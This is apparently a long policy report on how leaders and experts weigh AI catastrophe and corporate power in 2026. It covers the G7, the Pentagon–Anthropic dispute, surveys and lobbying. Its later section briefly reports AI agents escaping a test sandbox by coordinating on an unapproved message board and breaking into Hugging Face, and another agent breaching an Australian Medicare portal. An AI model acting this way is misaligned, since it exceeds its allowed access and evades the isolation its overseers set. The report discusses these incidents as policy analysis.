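That week the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) described growing European calls for independence in technology. On 17 June Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis joined the leaders for a working lunch. *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (Axios, 2026) also lists Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a Canadian lab, among the guests. It reports that Trump and his officials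 discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards.

According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), the G7 had held a formal summit session with company leaders only once before, when internet executives attended in 2011. The G7 Research Group called the AI executives "increasingly indispensable" to the conversation, although they govern no economy. The lunch could be evidence for Biden's fear, but hosts also invite people they hope to influence, and President Emmanuel Macron invited Altman personally. The executives also warned the leaders that companies should not govern AI by themselves, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026).

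American-led standards might restrain the companies, but European governments would then rely on the United States for that restraint as well as for the technology.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also fears depending on an AI company. The department began using a special version of Claude in March 2025 and later signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

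On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

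The department argues that soldiers can't rely on a tool if its maker may object to how they use it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said Anthropic had wanted officials to call in real time to request exceptions to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over decisions that belong to elected leaders. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that a vital supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

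Anthropic feared what the state could do with Claude. Amodei told the department that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would protect people less than it appears to. Anthropic added that its limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. It can't watch, change or shut down a model that the department has installed, and the department tests each new model before using it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

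Two courts have reached different results, because the department used two different laws:

| | Designation under a 2010 procurement law | Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Blocks this designation, but the department may still choose other suppliers | The department may remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

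In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

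For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

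Lin thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Lin may well be right about Hegseth's motives. But a customer who fears dependence could hold both beliefs, because loyalty matters most in a supplier the customer can't replace. Even Trump, who wanted Anthropic out of government immediately, allowed the department six months to phase out Claude.

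The department could reduce its dependence by buying from several labs, without punishing any of them. Anthropic's refusal alone doesn't prevent surveillance if a competitor will sell the government what it wants, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Only Congress can settle what the military may do with AI from any supplier.

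The dispute counts against the view that AI companies already dominate governments. The state cut one of the leading labs off from its largest potential customer within a few days, while the company took six months to win its first final judgment.

### The Pope on human responsibility

Pope Leo XIV took his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about workers and capital during the industrial revolution. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He also said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

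His point about personhood matters in practice because, if the law treated an AI agent as a person, a company could argue that the agent owed any damages. An agent that owned $1 million and caused $1 billion of harm could pay its victims a tenth of a cent on the dollar, while the people who built and profited from it paid nothing.

On limits to the use of force, the Pope is closer to Anthropic than to Hegseth, but he doesn't want a company to be the guardian of those limits. He said many of the right ethical principles are already known, but the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Unlike most people in this debate, he has no AI business to protect or election to win, but he also can't make a lab or an army comply.

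### Whether weaker companies would race faster

Breaking up the largest technology companies could make a catastrophe more likely. A rich company can delay a model for safety tests, but one struggling to survive may not be able to. Having more labs would also make restraint harder to coordinate. If three labs each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, and they decide independently, the chance that all three keep it is about 73%. With six labs, it falls to about 53%. Breaking up American companies would also leave China's intact.

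People who fear the companies' power can reply that concentration has so far helped to fund a race rather than prevent one. Google and Meta spend profits from search and advertising on AI, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic or OpenAI. Cutting these ties might slow the labs down by making it harder for them to raise money. A binding law on pacing would apply to six labs as well as to three, though enforcing it would take more work.

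Governments can reduce dependence in many ways without creating new labs. They can supervise critical suppliers directly, require cloud companies to let customers take their data elsewhere, or require banks to keep a second supplier that doesn't share the first one's software. They could also stop a company from favouring its own AI models on its own cloud. These measures cost money, because spare capacity sits idle most of the time, and they would do little about a lab that is close to building something it can't control. But the worry about racing applies mainly to splitting up a frontier lab, and hardly at all to measures such as letting a hospital move its records to another cloud.

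## What surveys of officials, executives and experts show

Most of the leaders quoted so far made the news because they said something striking. Surveys can show whether less famous people in similar positions agree with them. But pollsters have rarely asked officials or executives about catastrophe, and small changes in wording produce very different answers.

### National security officials

The best evidence on officials comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, which surveyed 111 people with experience in American national security between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council (Mauro,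 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to everyone who finished. This method tends to attract people who already care about AI, and 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that partnered on and supported the survey, hosts a public statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. This doesn't make the answers insincere, but they describe 111 interested people rather than the whole national security establishment.

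Here is how the same group answered four questions about danger:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What are the top three threats from AI to US national security? | 72% included misuse by adversaries, and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33%, and 87% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10% |
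| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said less than 1% |

The answers in this table are consistent with each other because an AI system can escape control without killing anyone, and a disaster that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. A journalist could still use the table to report either near-universal alarm or general calm.

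The question about control was also vague. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, probably in part because respondents pictured different events. On 21 July, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anyone who counts that as AI operating outside human control would now have to answer 100%, while someone thinking of a permanent takeover could still answer 1%.

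IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents put the limit below 1%, 12% put it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Of the 56 people who gave both an estimate and a limit, 34 (61%) put the risk at or above their own limit. The report's foreword calls them "a majority of respondents", but they were 31% of the full sample. Mauro quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the median estimate of 33%.

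The respondents agreed much more about what AI should never do than about the probability of a catastrophe. Nearly all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Smaller majorities wanted red lines against AI using lethal force without human authorisation (56%) and against AI in mass surveillance (52%), which are roughly the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. A government can act on such prohibitions without agreeing on that probability.

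Survey respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would appear before AI reached human-level ability across all domains, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. The sceptics' view counts against Dario Amodei's approach of asking for stronger rules only as new evidence arrives.

Security officials may also be more worried than technical specialists. In an optional section for people with relevant expertise, 70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Melissa Hopkins, who studies health security at Johns Hopkins, said at the launch event that she finds less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

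The 26% who saw at least a one-in-ten chance of mass death amount to about 29 people. If none of the other 239 people IST invited would have given such a high figure, the share among all 350 would be about 8%. That assumption is extreme, since many people ignore surveys because they are busy, but it shows how much the result could depend on who chose to answer.

### Chief executives

The most quoted figure on business leaders comes from a June 2023 poll of chief executives, which Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld conducted at an invitation-only virtual summit run by his leadership institute. Egan, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, reported that 42% thought AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. The poll had 119 respondents, so this was about 50 people. According to DailyAI's *42% of CEOs believe that AI could threaten human survival* (2023), 8% thought it could happen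 within five years, while 58% said they were not worried.

Sonnenfeld called the result "pretty dark and alarming", but an executive who saw one chance in a thousand of extinction could honestly agree that the "potential" existed. The poll took place about two weeks after Sam Altman and other AI leaders signed the statement on extinction risk, so some respondents may have been repeating what they had just read. The heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola took part, but running a large company doesn't give anyone special knowledge of AI.

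No comparable result seems to have appeared since. The published findings from Yale's September 2025 gathering of top executives were about trade and investment. Fortune (2025) reported that 71% thought tariffs had harmed their businesses and 62% did not plan to invest more in American manufacturing and infrastructure. In the May 2026 survey behind EY-Parthenon's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), geopolitics was the risk that had moved up chief executives' agendas, because of the conflict in the Middle East.

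In a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris, 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers (Fortune, 2026). This indirectly suggests that most business leaders don't expect a catastrophe, although a person can expect to prosper and still see a small chance of disaster.

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveys a wider group each year. In its latest survey, over 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, academia and elsewhere judged the severity of 33 global risks over the next two and ten years. The *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

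The low short-term rank may understate respondents' concern about AI. The Forum suggests that respondents may see AI risks as distant, or as part of other risks on the list, such as misinformation and armed conflict. Cyber insecurity ranked sixth, and a respondent who feared AI-powered hacking could have chosen that instead. The survey also took place before Claude Mythos Preview alarmed financial officials in April 2026. The main ranking pools everyone's answers, so it can't show whether executives are more or less worried than academics.

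### Legislators, their staff and local officials

Pollsters often survey congressional staff to learn what Congress thinks. Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, polls chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides several times a year with the firm LSG (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025*, 2025). In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% of these aides thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework. The aides were predicting what Congress would do, so their answers don't show how worried they are about AI.

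Other surveys of staff cover who should regulate AI. In the CNCT Capitol Pulse poll, 57% of congressional aides favoured a mixture of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. Journalists sometimes present aides' opinions as those of lawmakers. For example, Punchbowl based the article *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* on a survey of top staffers. Aides may know their employers' views well, but some may privately disagree with them.

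Surveys can reach many officials. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff for *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026), which reported that AI informs the views of 27% of them on a given topic, up from 17% in 2025. Adding a question about catastrophic risk to that survey would have produced a much larger sample than IST's.

NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes a database of members' views. The journalist Anusha Mathur found enough public statements and bills to classify 256 of the 535 members. Among those, nearly 70% of Republicans seemed generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats seemed generally critical. Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective". When she emailed members to check their labels, worried Democratic staff objected to the word "critical", and she moved about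 a dozen Democrats out of that group.

These labels don't measure fear of catastrophe. A member could be labelled critical for worrying about privacy, or positive for wanting more power stations for data centres. Since many of the statements were about regulation, the database may also make the parties look further apart on the danger than they are.

Research on local officials supports this suspicion. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms, but Democrats were more willing to regulate.

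ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Something other than ChatGPT may have caused these changes, but they suggest that officials' opinions were not yet firm.

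The harms these officials expected by 2050 were mostly social and political. Of those surveyed, 83% foresaw more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, and 53% a threat to American democracy. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, and 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Local officials have some influence on state law, but they can't block a frontier model or sign a treaty, so their views are a poor substitute for those of national leaders.

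*MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of British MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals, found that 44% felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* describes a YouGov poll of more than 100 MPs, in which 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. These figures don't show how many MPs fear a catastrophe.

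### How wording changes the experts' answers

Two large studies of AI experts seem to contradict each other. In the MIT-led study by Saeri and colleagues, the average expert gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed by University College London named an existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI.

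The studies surveyed different groups. The MIT-led team contacted AI risk specialists through a database, referrals and professional networks, and let others nominate themselves. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Participants rated only the risks they knew about. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design.

The London team instead emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Most of these researchers work on AI itself rather than its dangers, and 87% of them thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. They answered in June and July 2024, long before AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

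Differences in the questions explain much of the remaining gap. The MIT-led study counted harms far short of extinction as catastrophes. Its highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous AI capabilities, and it fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, partly because they counted only much deadlier events. They add that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

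Asking people for their top worry doesn't measure their other worries. In the London survey, malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Another 4% worried most about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The team counted this category separately from existential risk, even though losing control of AI is one way an existential catastrophe could happen. Someone who answered "jobs" could still believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

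O'Donovan and colleagues criticize that survey for asking researchers the probability of extinction. They argue that this treats researchers as if they could see the future, hides how uncertain they are (a precise percentage can make a guess look like a measurement), and leaves no room for other concerns. But answers to their own question don't show whether a researcher dismisses extinction or thinks it fairly likely and worries even more about something else.

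An official can sound alarmed in one survey and less worried in another without changing her beliefs. Suppose she thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone by 2050 and will almost certainly flood elections with fake videos. A 2% chance of losing eight billion lives is equivalent to 160 million expected deaths, so she would probably agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority, as 70% of American voters did in a 2023 poll. She could also tell Yale that AI had the potential to destroy humanity. But she might tell the London researchers that misinformation worried her most, and in IST's survey she could be among the 74% who put the chance of mass death below 10%.

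### How widely people fear the companies' power

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project. According to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and a network of foreign policy institutes abroad. It received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and 12% worked for a national government.

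Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost 70% of respondents expect frontier labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. This is the survey's best-known result, but the question was narrower. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked which type of nonstate actor was most likely to "gain the most leverage from AI". Respondents could choose frontier labs and large technology firms as a single option, or armed groups, advocacy networks, criminals or something else.

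The actor that gains the most leverage may not end up the most powerful, and few people were likely to expect advocacy networks to gain more from AI than the companies that build it. The question also didn't compare those companies with governments. In a separate question, 75% of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, but that category included militants and criminal gangs as well as firms. Together, the answers suggest that foreign policy experts expect technology companies to become stronger, but they don't show that experts expect companies to overpower governments.

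The experts also disagreed about how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected two or three, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI, and the experts' main concerns included regulatory capture.

European experts put this fear first in a smaller study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the think tank Demos Helsinki and the University of Turku invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of the first-round panel (about 12 of 22 people) were especially concerned about concentration of power, ahead of disinformation at 46%. Only five of the 22 were policymakers, from the European Commission and Parliament.

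The question partly determined this result, since people asked about democracy tend to think of power before pandemics. In the MIT-led study, which asked about harm in general, 23.5% of experts still placed the centralisation of power among their top three concerns, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. But only 3.9% of the London team's AI researchers named concentration of power as their single greatest worry. The fear, common among people who study policy, appears much less prominent among people who build AI.

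### Who remains unmeasured

Nobody seems to have surveyed heads of government, cabinet ministers, company directors or Chinese officials about catastrophic risk from AI. National legislators have answered polls about AI in general, but apparently not about the chance of a disaster. The existing surveys are also mostly about AI rather than the companies that make it, so they don't measure how many leaders blame the companies for the danger.

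A better survey would choose people at random from a complete list of the group being studied, such as the 535 members of Congress. If all 150 members it chose answered, its results would usually be within about seven percentage points of the result of asking all 535. Many would refuse, so the pollster should keep trying the same people instead of replacing them with more willing ones, and publish how many declined.

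All survey respondents should estimate the chance of the same event, for example that AI will kill more than 10 million people before 2050. They should do the same for nuclear war and pandemics, to show whether they give high numbers to every danger. Half could say whether AI risk deserves priority before estimating its probability, and half afterwards, to show how much the order affects their answers. Respondents should also say how much of the risk comes from the conduct of the largest companies and how much from governments, criminals or other users.

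Pollsters have a method for surveying politicians who might fear a leak. Each legislator privately rolls a die before saying whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Those who roll a one say yes regardless of their view, and the others answer truthfully, so a leaked "yes" doesn't prove that a legislator holds that view. If 40% say yes, about 17 percentage points come from legislators who rolled a one. The other 23 points come from the five-sixths who answered truthfully, so the real share who put the chance at 10% or more is about 28%.

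The pollster should repeat the survey at fixed intervals, because a single survey can go out of date within a week, as IST's partly did. Two sponsors with opposite interests, such as an AI safety charity and an industry association, could agree on the questions in advance. There are too few heads of frontier labs for percentages to mean much, so it would be more useful for each of them to write a dated forecast, with reasons, and let an independent body publish it later.

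## What changes leaders' minds

Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of American national security professionals, says many of them had recently had to update their predictions about AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), she adds that the summer's incidents came after the survey closed but would surely have influenced the results had they happened earlier. Leaders would behave this way if their fears followed the evidence, but donors, voters or their most recent briefing could also change their views.

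In 2026 most leaders seem to have interpreted new evidence as support for the view they already leaned toward. A few changed position, usually when they had other reasons to. Hardly anyone has measured a national leader's estimate of the danger before and after an event, so most of the evidence about what changes their minds comes from when they changed position and what they say about themselves.

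### Two break-ins and the official response

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside an OpenAI test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR investigated in August and concluded that they seemed to mainly want to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

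In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

It's much easier to show that these incidents changed what officials did than what they believed. California's lawsuit and Senator Josh Hawley's 16 questions to OpenAI both concern the Hugging Face attack, so neither would exist in that form without it. But Hawley had already criticised large technology companies for years, and he didn't write to OpenAI until September, although the company had disclosed the attack on 21 July. Congress had been on its summer break, and in September a researcher also resigned from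 Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, so nobody can separate the effect of the attack from that of the alarm around it.

Reports of AI agents getting into outside systems barely changed the White House's position. In late September, after a weekend of headlines about these incidents, technology executives arrived in Washington for another round of meetings. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, judged them "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". This suggests that incidents don't change leaders' minds by themselves. They can't settle the dispute between President Donald Trump and Amodei, who could agree that the damage was small and still disagree about what more capable agents would do.

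Australia may have been angered as much by the delay as by the danger. Officials can't respond to evidence they don't have, and the companies often decide when they get it. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A minister who seemed complacent in August may not have been told about these cases.

Local American officials became more pessimistic after ChatGPT's release, and this is still the clearest measured change in leaders' views after an event. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey that found this since the summer of 2026.

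### A Senate candidate and an essay

Within two days of Amodei's September essay, Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said it had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Rogers is a Trump ally, as Basu notes, but Trump was dismissing the same warning at the time.

Amodei's essay had an unusual advantage as evidence because a company that asks for limits on its own product appears to be arguing against its interest. A Republican who would ignore a protest group might listen to a chief executive. Rogers also said himself what changed his mind, which leaders rarely do.

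But Rogers also had electoral reasons to say it. He was running in a swing state about seven weeks before the election, and he had already won his party's nomination, so he no longer needed to please its primary voters. In July a large poll had found that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government safety test, and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* predicted growing pressure on lawmakers. Rogers may have believed everything in the essay and still have spoken up mainly because it was popular. Whether he says the same when no election is near would be a good test.

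Other politicians read the essay and kept their positions, and most seem to have used it to argue for what they already believed. David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson told the labs to slow themselves down. Lawmakers who already wanted strict rules took the essay as support for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026), although Amodei had asked for neither.

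### Who explains the technology to officials

Few politicians can judge a frontier model for themselves, so their views depend heavily on who explains it to them. In written answers to the national security survey, one respondent described a "dependence on industry voices" with no independent ability to evaluate the technology. Another called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". A third worried that this lack of expertise lets companies shape policy for profit. These are individual comments, but they come from people who have mostly worked in government.

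Officials who depend on the companies for information could become more or less worried about the risk. A lab's engineers might persuade a minister that the safeguards work, or that the next model will be dangerous. In both cases, the minister would be relying on people paid by the company under discussion.

In Britain, industry has had much more of this access than other groups. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counted ministers' meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind lab had 37 meetings there, while all the non-industry groups together had 28. Ministers are supposed to meet the industries they oversee, so the count doesn't prove undue influence. It also leaves out informal contact and meetings with special advisers.

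People who fear AI pay for advice to governments too. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows would draw attention to extinction and away from harms that AI was already doing. Horizon denied pursuing a policy agenda. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, so he had a financial stake in AI as well as a fear of it. The Future of Life Institute's support for the national security survey is another example of funded advice.

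It isn't clear how much these fellowships and grants have changed anyone's opinion. An office that asks for an AI fellow is probably interested in AI already. Measuring the effect would require comparing offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one and didn't get one, and no such comparison seems to exist.

ControlAI, a British group campaigning to prohibit superintelligence, has better records than most. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies had signed its statement, which cites the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords, has since led a push for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026).

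About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before meeting its staff later signed. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the meetings persuaded them, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. If only one in five accepted the invitation, about a tenth of the people the campaign approached would have signed. lgonza discloses belonging to a group that works with ControlAI.

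A lawmaker could sign the statement while putting the chance of extinction close to zero. The statement says only that scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. Signing does indicate some concern, because the statement also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.

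*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, ControlAI's account of its own campaign, reports that when the group first showed its draft to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". This matters for anyone who uses politicians' aides to guess what politicians think. The account also says that a lawmaker's background affected the conversation more than party did, and that it helped if they had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. Many were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people. Their surprise suggests that some of them lacked information rather than disagreed, though this is the impression of someone whose job is to persuade them.

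### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), one network, Leading the Future, wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who in November co-wrote the company's call for limits on superintelligence. He could consistently oppose fifty sets of state rules and still want a limit on the most powerful systems. The rival network, Public First, favours regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

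*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to track the two networks' spending, which totaled $50.7 million in the primaries. The networks spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. He lost the Democratic primary in June, though he might have lost anyway. He said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

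Campaign money can influence policy without changing anyone's mind. It can help elect people who already agree with the donor, or frighten those who disagree into keeping quiet. The second effect is almost impossible to measure, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record of the decision. A state politician who watched the Bores race could reasonably conclude that writing an AI law would bring millions of dollars into their next campaign, and that either side might spend more.

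After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and held about $34 million in cash, and only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Sledge attributes the change to a backlash in both parties. The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which suggests that its donors thought voters disliked its name. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports a watchdog's complaint that routing money this way breaks disclosure rules.

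Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, as did the candidate they spent the most on in the general election, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which has an interest in saying so, called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's fight against regulation. The president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, so its candidates might have lost anyway. Still, the results suggest that the money couldn't rescue a candidate in a bad year, which makes it less frightening to the next legislator with an AI bill.

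### Party and voters

Before ChatGPT, party had little to do with how urgent American politicians thought it was to regulate AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Only about 2% of those invited took part, so the figures are rough.

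Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did as a source to listen to on AI policy. Democrats were more likely to favour formal government regulation, by 67% to 38%. A legislator's party could therefore affect her fears indirectly, through the sources she trusts. If she listens mostly to companies, her view of the danger will change when theirs does, which may be why a warning from Amodei influenced Rogers when years of warnings from academics apparently had not.

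The wording of a bill also affects whether legislators divide by party. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some Republicans objected. The supporters then dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased and asked only that outsiders be able to inspect it. The heavily Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously. Two years later, Colorado's legislators split along party lines over AI and racial discrimination in insurance. Jacobson and colleagues think agreement is easier while a problem looks new and isn't associated with either party. Losing control of AI is arguably still such a problem, which could help explain why Hawley and Bernie Sanders both worry about it. That may not last, now that Trump has called the fear a hoax.

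In September 2026 Barack Obama pressed Democrats to take up AI as an issue. Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that, at an event with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, he suggested telling voters "Here's our plan for safety", along with plans for children and jobs. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) reports that he said AI could be "dangerous" if not properly managed. The New York Times, which broke the story, also reported that Obama had offered to be a sounding board for AI executives and had spoken to Amodei and Sam Altman.

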